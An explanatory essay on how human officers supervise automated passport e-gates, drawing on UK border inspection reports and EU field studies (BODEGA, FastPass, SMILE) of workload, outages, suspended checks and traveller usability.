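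Workload is how much a job demands compared with what the person doing it can handle. When three flights land together, an officer may have too many people to watch. Between flights, he may have so little to do that his mind wanders, which also makes him less vigilant.

Situation awareness means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. An incident at Stansted airport shows why it matters. According to AOL's *Electronic passport spoofing flagged up in watchdog report* (2018), a gate let a woman through on her cousin's passport. Two gates then refused the cousin, who was using the woman's passport. When the woman came back to hand over the right passport, a monitoring officer intercepted them both. The officer could work out what had happened from the two refusals and the woman's return, but if she had been travelling alone, only her face could have alerted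 the officer.

### Ten gates on one screen

Frontex expected one operator to supervise up to seven gates, while the UK's Border Force allows ten. The limit was five until 2017, according to *An inspection of ePassport gates* (Neal, 2022), a report by the then Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration. Border Force doubled the limit after an internal evaluation proposed automating many of the monitoring officer's decisions, so that the officer would be "doing less with each gate".

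The officer's screen shows live camera footage of the gates. The system sounds an alarm if someone forces a door, blocks it or follows another traveller in. It also flags watch-list matches and prompts the officer to approve travellers aged 12 to 17. Neal lists the officer's three main tasks at larger sites as making sure that people go through one at a time, monitoring watch-list matches and logging faults, and does not include comparing faces.

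The Home Office's *E-passport gates* (2019), a set of operating procedures, states that the officer monitoring the gates is not a "machine minder". He should overrule the system or challenge a traveller whenever necessary, and he must watch for people posing as eligible travellers. He also keeps the duties he would have at a passport desk, including looking out for trafficking and terrorism. The procedures state that he won't be held responsible for "gates system errors or failures", but that wording leaves unclear whether an impostor accepted by the gate is a system error or a lapse in his vigilance.

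If each gate admits one traveller every 20 seconds, ten gates admit 30 people a minute, which gives the officer supervising them two seconds for each. At five seconds per comparison, he could check 12 of the 30. If he chose them at random and missed half of the impostors he looked at, as people did in some experiments where impostors were rare, he would catch one in five of the impostors the gates had accepted. This rough estimate is generous because it assumes that he does nothing else and never tires.

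The procedures and Frontex both recommend no more than 30 minutes of continuous monitoring, and the procedures set a maximum of an hour. But officers told Neal's inspectors that stints of two or three hours were not uncommon. One found it hard to concentrate after two hours, while another still felt effective after three or four. Feeling effective is poor evidence of being effective, since officers seldom find out whom they have missed. Inspectors also heard that officers typically got about an hour of on-the-job training for the role.

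### What inspectors saw at three airports

Inspectors have been examining British gates since the first trials. During the Manchester airport trial, they wanted more people to use the gates and engineers to repair faults faster. The UK Border Agency replied that it had set a one-month target for 10% of eligible passengers to use them. By Neal's first inspection the target was 80%, and the main question had become whether staff could supervise so many people.

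The pandemic kept inspectors from observing the gates in detail during that inspection, so they relied largely on documents and video interviews. They returned in May 2023 and watched staff at Heathrow Terminal 4, Luton and Stansted. *A re-inspection of ePassport gates* (Neal, 2024) describes three roles. The monitoring officer watches the screens, the roving officer watches the queue before the gates, and the referrals officer examines people the gates have refused.

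The Home Office had accepted Neal's earlier recommendation that nobody should monitor the gates for more than an hour. It reissued its instructions and considered the matter closed. Inspectors then saw officers at Stansted monitor the gates for an hour and 45 minutes, and one at Luton said he had been at the screen for almost two hours. David Bolt, chief inspector before Neal and interim chief inspector after him, told a UK Parliament committee that the government had fully accepted about three-quarters of his nearly 500 recommendations, but warned that accepting a recommendation is different from carrying it out.

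There were also few officers in front of the gates. In its response to an earlier inspection of Stansted, the Home Office said any terminal with six or more gates must have a roving officer, and recommended at least two where there are more than ten gates. In 2023, inspectors found one roving officer at Stansted with 30 gates open, and staff admitted there was sometimes none. Roving officers at all three airports also spent time managing queues or answering travellers' questions.

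A roving officer can notice things that no monitoring screen shows. Inspectors saw one examine the passport of a traveller eligible for the gates, find pages missing and send him to a forgery specialist. A gate reads the data page and the chip, so it could have accepted the same passport.

Situation awareness is also harder to maintain when three people each see part of the scene and can't easily talk. At Heathrow the officers had no radios and shouted or waved to one another. A referrals officer there left the desk to deal with a database alert without telling the duty manager. A monitoring officer used his own mobile phone to report it, and eight minutes passed before a manager arrived. Officers at Luton had radios and could reach one another immediately.

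During one incident at Stansted, the exit doors of a gate stuck open, so the next traveller could have walked through unchecked. The monitoring officer noticed at once, left his station, stopped the traveller who had just come out and asked a colleague to confirm that the system had cleared him. Under Border Force guidance, monitoring officers should not leave their stations, because nobody would then be watching the other gates. Two other monitoring officers were on duty this time, but an officer working alone would have had to leave either the open gate or the rest of the row unwatched.

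Neal concluded that protection of the border was "neither effective nor efficient". He based this judgement about staffing and equipment on visits to three airports, and the inspectors did not measure how many impostors got through. The government published the findings about nine months after receiving them, according to BBC News' *Airport borders not working properly, sacked immigration watchdog found*. In its reply, the Home Office (2024) described the staff as dedicated and said some factors at airports were beyond its immediate control.

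### Refusals and wrongly accepted travellers

At the time of Neal's first inspection, the Home Office aimed for the gates to refuse fewer than 8% of travellers. Its guidance told referrals officers that up to 75% of refusals came from failed face comparisons, and that they should always assume a refused traveller might be an impostor. If 10,000 people used the gates and 8% were refused, officers would see 800 people, including up to 600 whose faces had not matched.

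A better algorithm greatly reduces that second number. Neal saw a document predicting that a planned upgrade would wrongly refuse fewer than 0.1% of travellers, or ten people in 10,000. (The predicted rate of wrong acceptances is less clear. Neal gives it as about 0.01% and also as one in 100,000, but 0.01% is one in 10,000.)

By 2023, outdated records were causing many of the refusals at Luton and Stansted. After the UK left the EU, some European residents had applied twice for permission to stay, failing the first time and succeeding the second. The gates still refused them because the first refusal remained on file. Stansted had six referrals officers on duty to handle the number of passengers the gates turned away.

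Desks there also have cameras with face recognition software, which officers can use to check whether a passport belongs to the traveller. Inspectors didn't see anyone use them at any of the three airports. Neal suggests this may be because so many refusals had nothing to do with faces. That would be a sensible reason not to use the cameras in those cases, but an officer who has spent the morning correcting old files may treat the next refusal as another clerical problem, even if the face didn't match.

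The system gives the referrals officer a code for why the gate refused a traveller, but local managers stopped receiving a breakdown of refusals by reason when Border Force changed its database system in 2021. They can see how many people the gates refused, but not how many failed the face comparison or whether one gate is performing worse than the rest. The mix of reasons is also still changing. The government's advice to travellers, *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)*, updated in November 2026, lists missing digital travel permission among the common causes.

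Wrong acceptances are much harder to count. The Home Office gave Neal details of 60 "control breaches" since 2018, in which a gate let someone through in error. Most came from gate failures, and others from the actions of travellers, officers or airport staff. Sixty is tiny for gates that handle tens of millions of people a year, but it includes only the errors somebody noticed, so it can't be used to estimate the false match rate.

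### Do officers lose the skill?

Before the pandemic, 70% to 80% of eligible passengers in the UK used the gates. Officers therefore compare far fewer faces than they would if everyone came to a desk, and many of the travellers they do examine are people the gates have refused. Their skill at comparing faces seems likely to fade.

Officers may lose skill at face comparison itself when gates do most of it, but this is a conjecture, and there is some reason to doubt it. Passport officers in Sydney were no more accurate after many years in the job than after a few. If practice without feedback doesn't improve the skill, losing that practice may not do much harm. A test would measure the same officers before and after gates took over most of their work, and compare them with officers who had stayed at desks.

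Questioning people and handling passports may depend more on practice. Neal cites a draft Home Office review of a 2019 change that let seven more nationalities, including Americans and Australians, use the gates. After the change, officers refused entry to fewer people from these countries and referred fewer to counter-terrorism police. The Home Office had not established why. Officers may have had fewer chances to question these travellers, in which case the figures are not evidence of lost skill.

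An example from Glasgow fits that explanation. Officers there sometimes closed the gates for flights they considered high-risk and examined everyone in person. They told inspectors this had helped them identify possible victims of modern slavery. This is only their account, but it suggests they could still do the work when travellers came to them.

Rotation should also protect their skills. Border Force moves officers between monitoring and other duties during the day, and the desks stay open for people who can't use the gates. Staff who never learned the skills are a more immediate concern. More than half of the roving officers inspectors watched at Heathrow and Luton were seasonal workers, who had less training than permanent staff.

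### When the gates stop

During a two-hour visit to Stansted, Neal's inspectors saw four outages. One lasted two minutes, and the longest stopped a bank of five gates for about 15 minutes. Monitoring officers had to log the faults and try to restart the machines, which took their attention away from the gates still working. Staff and the duty manager kept disruption to a minimum.

Officers' impressions of reliability differ widely from the official figures. In the first inspection, one officer claimed the gates were down about 30% of the time, while central data regularly showed them available more than 99% of the time. Officers may remember the bad days best, or the data may miss short faults.

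The Home Office also told Neal that a failure of every gate in the country was "highly unlikely", because ports install them in separate banks of five. This limits the effect of a broken door, but a fault in a shared network can still stop every bank. On the evening of 7 May 2024, a network problem stopped e-gates at airports across the UK until after midnight. Neal had raised concerns about outages more than two years earlier, according to UKAuthority's *Home Office plans two new IT systems for e-passport gates*.

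In a large outage, officers who had too many travellers to watch must examine them all themselves. If 30 gates each admit three travellers a minute, they admit 90 in total. An officer at a desk who spends 45 seconds on each person admits four every three minutes, so matching the gates would take about 68 officers. No airport keeps that many in reserve, so either the queue grows or the officers spend less time on each person. Experiments on time pressure suggest that shorter comparisons would be less accurate, and the officers would also be working without the machine's verdict when they were most rushed.

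Managers sometimes close the gates deliberately. The gates are meant to admit one person at a time, but in 2020 Heathrow withdrew the staff who guided passengers through them, and several people carrying babies got in. Border Force officers stopped them all, but after repeated incidents managers closed the gates in Terminal 2 on 13 September. They were open about the closure and the reason for it, and the gates reopened two days later, after the airport had fixed the problem by providing more staff. The operating procedures similarly require a duty manager to authorise any closure during advertised hours and record the reason.

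### Who may relax a check

When queues become too long, managers may also drop part of the check to keep people moving. British officials did this with Secure ID, a system that compared arriving visa holders' fingerprints with those they had given when they applied. Vine (2012), in *An investigation into border security checks*, found that staff had suspended it 482 times in about 17 months between 2010 and 2011, including 463 times at Heathrow. Where the records gave start and end times, most suspensions had lasted between one and four hours.

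Secure ID had no written policy, so John Vine, the chief inspector at the time, could not always establish whether anyone had authorised a suspension. In May 2011 the Home Secretary, Theresa May, expressly ruled out relaxing Secure ID, but Heathrow suspended it another 106 times by the start of November. Public Finance Focus' *MPs slam 'highly troubling' relaxation of border checks* reports that Brodie Clark, the head of Border Force, argued that ministers had approved a policy in 2007 that allowed suspensions. Vine examined that policy and found that it let staff suspend watch-list checks for health and safety reasons but didn't apply to visa holders.

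Even where the 2007 policy applied, nobody had settled when a long queue became a danger to health and safety. Staff suspended watch-list checks 354 times, mainly at British controls in France and Belgium. Vine thought this was more often than ministers had expected. The records were also poor, and the ports' records did not match the central ones.

When officers at Heathrow stopped checking fingerprints, they still checked visa holders against the watch-list and examined their documents, which limited the risk. But the suspensions came mainly at the busiest hours at the country's busiest airport. An impostor who knew this could have chosen a flight at those hours, whereas he could not have predicted an officer's decision about him.

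May (2012) told Parliament in *Home Secretary's statement on border security* that the government had suspended Clark and restored full controls. Vine recommended that ministers set a minimum standard of checks, specify who could approve any reduction, and receive regular figures on every suspension of checks. The Home Office promised a new operating mandate listing the mandatory checks for each group of travellers.

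The EU now faces a similar problem with its Entry/Exit System (EES), which began operating in stages in October 2025. Officers have to collect a face image and fingerprints from visitors who are not yet enrolled, which takes longer than stamping a passport. *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints* (Macdonald, 2026) reports that, by August 2026, authorities were saying they had to switch the system off when there were more travellers than it could handle. Officers can't collect biometrics while it is off.

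During a suspension, an officer can still compare a visitor with the passport photograph, but not with records from an earlier visit, which can reveal that someone has returned under another name. The suspension can also affect later checks. If a first-time visitor enters without giving biometrics, the next officer to check that person has no stored face or fingerprints to use for comparison.

A manager at a crowded crossing may have good reason to stop collecting fingerprints, especially if the crush endangers people. The British case suggests that the rules should authorise such suspensions in advance and define the conditions for them, such as a measured waiting time or number of people in the hall. The manager should record when the suspension began and ended, which checks continued and how many visitors entered without giving biometrics. The border authority could then see whether it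 had an occasional emergency or too few staff every Saturday morning. It could also collect the missing biometrics when those visitors left.

### Passport-free gates and walk-through cameras

Newer systems require travellers to do less, and they change what the officer can see. UK airports have begun to introduce gates that eligible people can pass through without showing a passport, according to Euronews' *UK airport e-gates to become passport-free and contactless by early 2027* (2026).

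Such a gate needs a photograph from somewhere other than the chip. Whether the traveller is already expected or the system has to search for the face among many records, the officer needs to see which record the system chose and the photograph in it. A green light alone would show only that the system had matched the traveller to someone.

The barrier still gives the officer a moment to intervene before the traveller leaves the gate. After a refusal, an officer can ask for the passport and examine it as before, but nobody needs to open the passport of a traveller the gate accepts. To find missing pages, a roving officer would have to stop people and ask for their passports.

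In the United States, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) is trying to photograph people without making them stop. *CBP tests walk-through facial recognition for long-elusive land-border biometric exit* (Kimery, 2026) reports a trial with pedestrians at Progreso, on the Texas border with Mexico. CBP also wants walk-through facial comparison at 38 airport terminals for Global Entry, its programme for travellers it has vetted in advance (Kimery, 2026, *CBP seeks walk-through biometric facial comparison at 38 airport terminals*). The existing Global Entry portals require people to stand still and face the camera.

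Without a barrier, a traveller who is refused can keep walking. Suppose an officer stands ten metres beyond the camera and people walk at 1.3 metres a second. He has less than eight seconds to receive the alert, pick the right person out of a moving group and step forward. A photograph of the traveller on his screen would help him find the person, but he would have little time to compare the traveller's face with the one on file. Faces turned away from the camera would also cause more failed comparisons, so he might need to stop people often.

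Barriers avoid some of this, and American airports are adding them too. *TSA, CBP expand biometric and digital ID programs for air travel* (Liang, 2026) describes new e-gates from the Transportation Security Administration, which runs airport security checks. If a gate doesn't open, the person stays in front of it until somebody decides what to do.

A missed error has different consequences when people are leaving the country. If the system at a land crossing mistakes one pedestrian for another, it may record a departure for the wrong person, who could then stay after his visa expires while the database shows that he has left. An officer who stops the pedestrian can correct the record by checking the passport. Once the pedestrian has crossed the border, the officer can only compare the stored photographs, and he has no reason to do so unless something else casts doubt on the match.

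## What BODEGA, FastPass and other field studies found

Inspectors visit gates mainly to check whether staff run them properly. Researchers on two EU projects, BODEGA and FastPass, went to border crossings to study what guards pay attention to, how a new gate changes their work, and why travellers get stuck.

VTT, a Finnish research centre, led BODEGA from June 2015 to October 2018. The project aimed to learn how automation changes border guards' work and travellers' experience. *BOrdDErGuArd*, its entry in the EU research database CORDIS, lists a cost of €4,999,238, all funded by the EU. In its call for proposals, the European Commission had asked for an analysis of the psychological factors that affect guards' performance, and had asked which border tasks could be automated further and which need a person.

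*Future outlook*, a set of slides about the project by Toivonen, reports about 100 interviews or observations of guards at 14 air, sea, road and rail crossing points in seven countries. That is about seven interviews or observations per crossing point. The researchers also interviewed and observed travellers. The number of countries is slightly uncertain because *A Framework for Understanding Human Factors Issues in Border Control Automation* (Kulju, Ylikauppila and colleagues, 2019) refers to field studies in six. The slides may include a later visit, or they may count the countries of the project's partners. *BODEGA*, by the International Union of Railways (UIC), one of those partners, lists seven such countries.

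Some of the crossing points had only manual checks, according to UIC's *BODEGA consortium participates in a joint conference co-organised by eu-LISA and FRONTEX* (2018). Guards there could describe their work and what they expected from gates, but they had no gates at their own crossing points to evaluate.

### The factors in a guard's work

Kulju and colleagues combined the field studies with earlier research to produce a framework of what affects a border check. It has four interacting parts: the guard, the traveller, the task, and the technology and tools. Five human factors influence how well these work together.

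The first is trust, or how far the guard relies on the gate. Too much trust leads to automation bias and too little leads to disuse, so the aim is for trust to match how well the gate performs.

A guard's workload depends on the travellers and equipment as well as the flight schedule. Guards in two halls with the same number of passengers can have very different workloads if one hall has a passport reader that people find confusing.

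Planners can easily overlook guards' motivation when planning a gate. A guard who joined to catch smugglers may spend the shift telling people to take off their hats. If he starts to think the machine does the real work, he may put less effort into the work left to him.

Situation awareness also changes, because a guard at a monitoring station follows several travellers at once and has to form an impression of each from photographs, icons and camera views.

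The last factor is skill. Kulju and colleagues point out that guards need new skills to work with automation. A guard has to interpret alerts and handle exceptions at the gates, and still be able to carry out a full check by hand.

The framework sets all this within four environments: operational, organisational, legal, and social and cultural. These include the layout of the hall, the shift rota, the rules on who may decide, and what travellers expect from officials. The results fall into two groups: the guard's performance (decisions, errors and customer service) and the performance of the whole system (speed, security, cost, fairness and well-being).

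Moving an airport's monitoring station from the hall to a back room saves floor space, but this change in the operational environment may weaken security. The guard can no longer see the queue, so his situation awareness suffers. He also has less evidence of his own to check the gate's decision against, so he may rely on it more. If he finds the room dull and isolated, his motivation falls too.

The framework helps trace effects like these and gives a manager a list of things to examine before buying gates. It doesn't show how strong each effect is, so a manager with money for one improvement can't use it to choose between shorter monitoring shifts and a better screen.

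### What a gate takes away

*Human factors approach to study border control automation impacts and needs* (Le Guellec, Megard and colleagues, 2018) analysed guards' current work to assess how gates and kiosks would affect them. *eGates in airports* (Papavasileiou, Paraskevas and Edmunds, 2025), a systematic review of research on the gates, summarises the main findings: guards have to adapt to changing situations all day, while training and change management often lag behind the technology.

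A guard at a booth can adapt the check when a traveller's story sounds odd, but an e-gate follows the same steps for everyone. Abomhara, Yayilgan and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of primary stakeholders' views on the deployment of biometric technologies*, point out that the gate sends doubtful cases to a guard without any questioning first.

A guard might settle a small doubt in ten seconds by asking a traveller whether she has had her hair cut or lost weight. The gate can't ask, so it can only try again or refuse her, and she may then be referred to an officer who has to start from the beginning.

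Fabritius (2024) interviewed Finnish border guards about their role as human decision-makers. The study treats the choice between letting a traveller pass and sending them for further inspection as the key decision in a frontline check, and an e-gate makes that choice before an officer does.

Le Guellec and colleagues see the machine as a tool that should let guards concentrate on assessing risk during manual checks. This makes sense if gates free enough staff to do those checks properly, though an impostor whom the gate accepts never reaches a manual check. Le Guellec and colleagues also say managers need to pay attention to how much guards trust the gates.

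### BODEGA's advice and tools

CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, the project's final summary, groups BODEGA's recommendations into four areas:

- Guards' well-being, through better working conditions and equipment.
- The organisation of their work, including shifts, cooperation, motivation and the way managers introduce change.
- Security, through better use of automated tools.
- Contact between guards and travellers.

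The researchers recommended that managers plan how to present new technology to the team as well as how to install it. They also recommended giving everyone involved more information about the process and taking account of cultural and personal differences between travellers. They called these measures "soft" because they cost little and don't challenge the spread of automation.

The advice is sensible, but the public summary is general. It mentions shift work but not how long a guard should watch the gates, and equipment but not what screen to use. The researchers intended the advice to supplement Frontex's guidelines and said that particular types of border and system might need their own studies.

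BODEGA's *Responsible Research and Responsible Innovation Recommendations* (2018) criticises the common assumption that removing people makes a process faster, safer and better. It calls for continuing political and social analysis of whether new border technology serves its stated aims, such as fighting terrorism and managing migration.

BODEGA put its results into an online collection called the PROPER Toolbox. The project's products included software for evaluating document readers, an interface for mobile devices, a method for assessing contactless fingerprint capture, and two games. BodeGame is a simulation in which guards practise using technical systems, verifying documents and dealing with people. PASS is a card game with digital stories that teaches travellers about crossing a border.

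Most outsiders can't examine the toolbox. Veikko Ikonen, the project's coordinator, explained in CORDIS's *A human impact approach to smarter border control* that access was restricted because much of the information could be sensitive and was meant only for border authorities. That may justify withholding a description of a gate's weaknesses, but the restriction also makes it hard for other researchers to test whether the advice on matters such as shifts or screens works.

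UIC's *BODEGA project* (2017) also invited travellers to fill in an online questionnaire about their experience of border checks and their views on future ones. It took 15 to 20 minutes and was available only in English, so it probably missed many of the people who have most trouble with instructions at a gate. None of the five publications that CORDIS lists for the project mentions the survey in its title, but the list is incomplete, since it omits the framework by Kulju and colleagues.

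Most of BODEGA's published field research is qualitative. Interviews and observation are good ways to learn that training comes too late or that an alarm is annoying, but they can't be used to count the impostors a guard misses, because neither the guard nor the researcher knows which travellers are impostors. The framework includes human error among its outcomes, but the published studies did not measure guards' error rates.

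### Three trials of new gates

FastPass built gates and tested them with real travellers. Toivonen and Kojo describe how the researchers adapted one basic design to an airport, a seaport and a road crossing.

The Vienna trial used two gates from different manufacturers, next to the manual booths for arriving passengers. In the first stage, travellers scanned their passports at the entrance, and cameras recognised their faces as they walked through. In the second stage, travellers went to one of four kiosks, which checked the passport and the face. They then used the passport as a token to open the gate, where the system compared the face again and checked that only one person was inside. The third stage simulated a scheme for registered travellers and didn't count as a real border crossing. One option in this stage let travellers use their face instead of the passport as the token.

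For cruise passengers at Piraeus, the researchers put registration kiosks on the ship. The kiosks had no network connection, so staff carried the data ashore on a USB stick. A gate in the terminal then recognised passengers as they walked up and checked them against a list of expected names. If the door stayed shut, an officer dealt with the passenger.

At Moravita, where people stayed in their cars, a driver first registered at a kiosk, which also scanned the vehicle's documents. On the approach to the border, a camera read the number plate and a barrier opened. When the car stopped between two barriers, two terminals moved up to its windows. The driver and passenger placed their passports on the readers and looked into infrared cameras. A guard saw the results on a screen and decided when to raise the exit barrier.

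That last step makes Moravita different from most e-gates, where the barrier opens if the guard does nothing. A distracted guard might let an impostor through an ordinary e-gate, but at Moravita he would delay a car. He has to press the button to let the car through, though he could still do so without comparing the faces.

Kiosks also give the guard an earlier look at the traveller. Toivonen and Kojo think splitting the process in two allows better early warning of risky cases. But it also adds a second place where travellers can get confused, and they need to know which machine comes first and where to find the next one.

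### Where travellers go wrong

Most travellers use e-gates rarely, and often when they are tired, stressed and in an unfamiliar building. *A framework for biometric and interaction performance assessment of automated border control* (2017) found a major user error in 30.96% of interactions in a live trial, which Papavasileiou and colleagues place at Auckland airport. Some of those travellers may still have got through, so the figure isn't a refusal rate.

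Toivonen and Kojo base their account of these problems on earlier research, surveys and observations of travellers, interviews with guards, and the three trials. People often fail to notice instructions, or read them only after something has gone wrong. They prefer to watch the person in front, which doesn't work when a crowd hides the gate. Non-EU travellers in particular seldom know that they can use a self-service check.

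The passport reader causes the most difficulty. Passports and identity cards vary in size and material, and travellers aren't sure how to lay them on the glass. When the reader rejects a document, travellers often can't tell why, so they can't correct the mistake. Some don't know when to enter or leave the gate. Observers see this uncertainty in restless movement and half-finished actions.

Toivonen and Kojo recommend showing each instruction when the traveller needs it, with pictures or a short animation instead of text. Simple spoken messages can help, but familiar symbols are better than complicated spoken messages. They want a design so clear that nobody needs help.

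Designers can reasonably aim for that, but it is risky for managers to assume it when deciding how many staff to put in the hall. Papavasileiou and colleagues cite a survey at Dubai airport in which the lack of staff assistance was a key reason for people's low interest in using the gates. Even at a well-designed gate, some first-time users will want to ask someone for help.

Immediate, specific feedback is the most useful improvement for document placement. If the passport lies the wrong way round, the machine should tell the traveller to turn it before the whole check fails. It should give the same kind of feedback when glasses spoil a photograph or the traveller puts the wrong finger on a fingerprint reader. Toivonen and Kojo also suggest that the door open only after the traveller has picked up the passport, and that designers avoid flat surfaces where people leave things behind.

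The camera's position and timing matter because travellers look where the task directs them, and someone reading a screen at waist height is looking down. Toivonen and Kojo therefore advise taking the picture when the traveller would naturally be facing the camera. A single camera fixed at the eye level of an average adult would also photograph a very tall person from below and a wheelchair user from above, if it captured the wheelchair user's face at all. Grother found that errors increase as a face turns away from the camera, so an adjustable camera, or several at different heights, should improve accuracy as well as access.

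### Who can't or won't use a gate

For physical access, Toivonen and Kojo ask for readers within comfortable reach, room for trolleys and backpacks, and attention to travellers with special needs. High walls and barriers make some people anxious. At a road crossing, drivers have to stop close enough to reach the equipment, and designers have to protect it from rain, cold, wind and glare.

Some travellers can operate the gate correctly and still fail the biometric check. Papavasileiou and colleagues describe interviews with 50 patients who had had corrective jaw surgery. Most reported difficulties at automated checks, because their faces no longer matched their passport photographs. A new photograph or a second biometric might help these travellers, but a better animation wouldn't.

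A second biometric helped more passengers use the gates at Madrid and Barcelona airports. According to the same review, the share who could use them rose from 85.45% to 95.22% after the system began to combine more than one biometric. The share who couldn't fell from about one in seven to one in 21.

In research at Melbourne airport, people aged 16 to 44 were more likely to use the gates than those aged 45 and over. Older people might find the gates harder to use, but they might instead prefer an officer or be less willing to try something new.

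The review also reports five kinds of non-user from a study of two large airports in northern Europe: resisters, rejecters, the excluded, the expelled and the unaware. An airport that wants more people to use its gates may persuade the unaware with signs, but signs don't help people whom the rules or the equipment exclude. Those people need a staffed desk without a much longer queue.

### How a failed attempt becomes work for an officer

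Toivonen and Kojo report that travellers' difficulties directly affect guards' work. A wrongly placed passport first holds up the gate. If the traveller runs out of attempts, an officer then has to find out what went wrong and carry out the check.

Suppose ten gates each take one traveller every 20 seconds, or 1,800 people an hour between them. If 5% fail because of mistakes in using the gate, officers have to deal with 90 extra people. At 45 seconds each, the work comes to:

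90 × 45 seconds = 4,050 seconds, or 67.5 minutes

That is more than one officer can do in an hour. Halving the failure rate would save about 34 minutes of officer time per hour, even with the same face recognition algorithm. These numbers are invented, but they show why a clearer picture on the passport reader may help as much as an extra member of staff at busy times.

The failures also make it harder to spot impostors among the refusals. In the earlier example of 10,000 travellers, a better algorithm cut the number of honest people refused from 500 to 100, which raised the share of impostors among the refusals from 1.4% to 6.5%. If another 400 honest people failed the face comparison because they looked down or moved, the share would fall back to 1.4%.

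Letting travellers try again reduces this load. Toivonen and Kojo recommend several attempts before a refusal, but with a low limit on their number and total time. There is a security reason for a limit as well. If an impostor had an independent one in a thousand chance of passing each comparison, three attempts would give him a chance of:

1 − 0.999³ ≈ 0.3%

The real increase should be smaller, because each attempt compares the same two faces and the results will usually agree. But an impostor can change his expression or angle between attempts, so extra attempts help him a little.

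The handling of refused travellers also affects the workload. Toivonen and Kojo recommend letting them continue forward, with doors or barriers steering them to a guard, rather than sending them back through the queue. This keeps the gate moving and spares the traveller some embarrassment. It requires a free guard at the other end and barriers that reliably separate refused travellers from accepted ones.

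At a land crossing, one failure can hold up everyone in the lane. Abomhara and colleagues surveyed guards, who said an ordinary car takes 3 to 15 minutes even when nothing is suspicious. A driver who can't get the passport reader to work from the car seat might delay every vehicle behind by several minutes.

### The guard's screen

Usability matters for guards as well. FastPass gave guards a monitoring screen in a booth at the airport, on a tablet at the seaport and in a control room at the road crossing. The screen showed the passport's data page, the passport photograph, the live face, the results of the document and database checks, and a view of the surrounding area. Guards could send anyone to a manual check and open the doors themselves.

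The screen reported the face comparison as a yes or no, without the similarity score that Mueller and colleagues recommend showing.

Toivonen and Kojo advise putting only the information a guard needs on the main screen, with settings and administrative tasks elsewhere, and making urgent messages look different from trivial ones. They say the guard shouldn't have to follow too many video streams or too many events at nearly the same time, and everything should fit on one or two monitors. For physical comfort, they also mention lighting, temperature, noise and sensibly positioned equipment.

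They want guards to have all the information about a traveller that they would have in a manual check, but they also want the system to run without the guards' continuous attention. These aims are hard to combine, because a guard who attends only when the system alerts him will handle exceptions efficiently but miss false matches.

FastPass's security researchers modelled the actions of travellers and guards and concluded that guards very rarely made mistakes. Toivonen and Kojo don't define a mistake or give a rate, so it is hard to know which errors this covers. Guards may rarely press the wrong button but still often misjudge faces, as the Sydney passport officers did. The finding therefore offers some reassurance about how guards operate the equipment, but very little about how many impostors they would catch.

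### What guards and travellers want

Abomhara and colleagues did their research for SMILE, an EU project on biometric checks at land borders. They visited Nădlac, on the Romanian-Hungarian border, and Ruse, on the Bulgarian-Romanian border. They also surveyed 40 guards and 90 travellers online.

The guards were enthusiastic about biometrics, which they expected to make identification faster and more accurate, relieve them of tiring manual checks, and help them reject impostors. They also wanted mobile devices to take to vehicles. But their crossings had no automated gates or mobile biometric devices, so they were describing hopes more than experience. They already collected fingerprints, mostly in second-line checks, and complained that collecting and verifying biometrics could take a long time.

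Among the travellers who answered, 70.4% had experienced long queues and 80.9% agreed that automation should improve the flow at crossings, but 65.2% expected difficulties with an automated system. Of those who expected difficulties, 62.3% mentioned a lack of knowledge about the technology, 59% security and privacy, and 44.3% the technology's complexity.

Worries about the theft or misuse of personal data came up in 46.7% of answers, and the same share thought that extensive data collection could violate their privacy. Abomhara and colleagues describe the two groups' views as conflicting, with guards stressing security and convenience while travellers stress their rights. Their figures suggest more agreement, since most travellers wanted both automation and protection from its risks.

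Concern about privacy may not keep many people away from gates. Papavasileiou and colleagues describe research with American travellers in which usefulness and ease of use influenced people's intentions more than privacy did. Privacy still deserves attention, since people may accept a system they dislike when the alternative is an hour in a queue.

The SMILE samples can't represent all guards or travellers. The researchers recruited guards who were easy to reach and willing to answer. Nearly three-quarters of the travellers were men, 80% were under 45, and 14.4% had never crossed an EU land border. If older people have more trouble with gates, the survey underestimated the difficulties.

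Among travellers who described the main problems at crossings, 43.1% mentioned communication with guards, and the same share mentioned a lack of information. A gate with good symbols could spare some travellers a conversation in a language they barely speak, but those refused by the gate still need to talk to a guard and also have to explain a problem.

### How few studies look at the guards

Papavasileiou and colleagues found 40 publications on airport e-gates from 2004 to early 2025. Few of them focus on guards, who have to deal with the machine's mistakes. In a table, the researchers classify 23 publications as mainly about the machine, 12 as mainly about passengers and five as mainly about guards. They write in the text that only 5% of the literature focuses on guards, but five out of 40 is 12.5%.

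Even those five studies mostly don't examine the guard's judgement. Two are BODEGA's field studies. A third surveys guards in Nairobi about how they think gates affect security. A fourth simulates staffing at Taiwan's Taoyuan airport and concludes that the airport would still need about 98% of its immigration officers, even though their working hours could fall by more than half. The fifth uses a simulated border check to test how well guards recognise morphed photographs and match passport pictures to "live" faces.

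The review's search explains part of the shortage. The researchers looked for English-language publications that mentioned e-gates and airports, and they left out inspection reports. They would have missed a face-matching experiment with passport officers if it never mentioned a gate. But such experiments measure errors without the queue, the alarms and the row of gates. None of the five studies in the review measured how often a guard at a working gate stops an impostor the machine has accepted.

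## Watch-list hits, risk flags and lie-detection trials

An officer who doubts an e-gate's face-matching result can compare the live picture with the passport photograph and decide whether they match. Other systems issue warnings that a traveller may be on a watch-list, fits the pattern of a smuggler or was probably lying, and officers can't check most of these just by looking.

Suppose a system flags a woman because she paid cash for her ticket the day before her flight, and she explains that her father has fallen ill. The flag may still have been reasonable even if she is telling the truth, because it means only that people who book this way are more often smugglers than other passengers are. One honest traveller doesn't disprove that. To test it, someone would have to follow up a large number of flagged travellers and compare them with people the system had not flagged.

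Officers therefore rely on a risk flag differently from a face match. When a gate wrongly accepts a face, the officer may not look, or the gate's decision may sway him (automation bias), but the evidence of the error is on his screen. With a risk flag, he usually has no opinion of his own about the traveller to check it against. He can follow the flag, ignore it or look for more evidence. His choice will probably depend on whether he knows the reason for the flag, how much he trusts the system, and what happened with the last few people it flagged.

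The last few people an officer searched are a poor guide to whether a flag works. Suppose one flagged traveller in 50 carries drugs, against one in 5,000 of everyone else. The flag is very informative, but an officer who searches 20 flagged travellers has a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of finding nothing, and may decide that the flags are useless. An officer who searches only flagged travellers can also come to trust a worthless flag, because he never learns what he would have found on the others.

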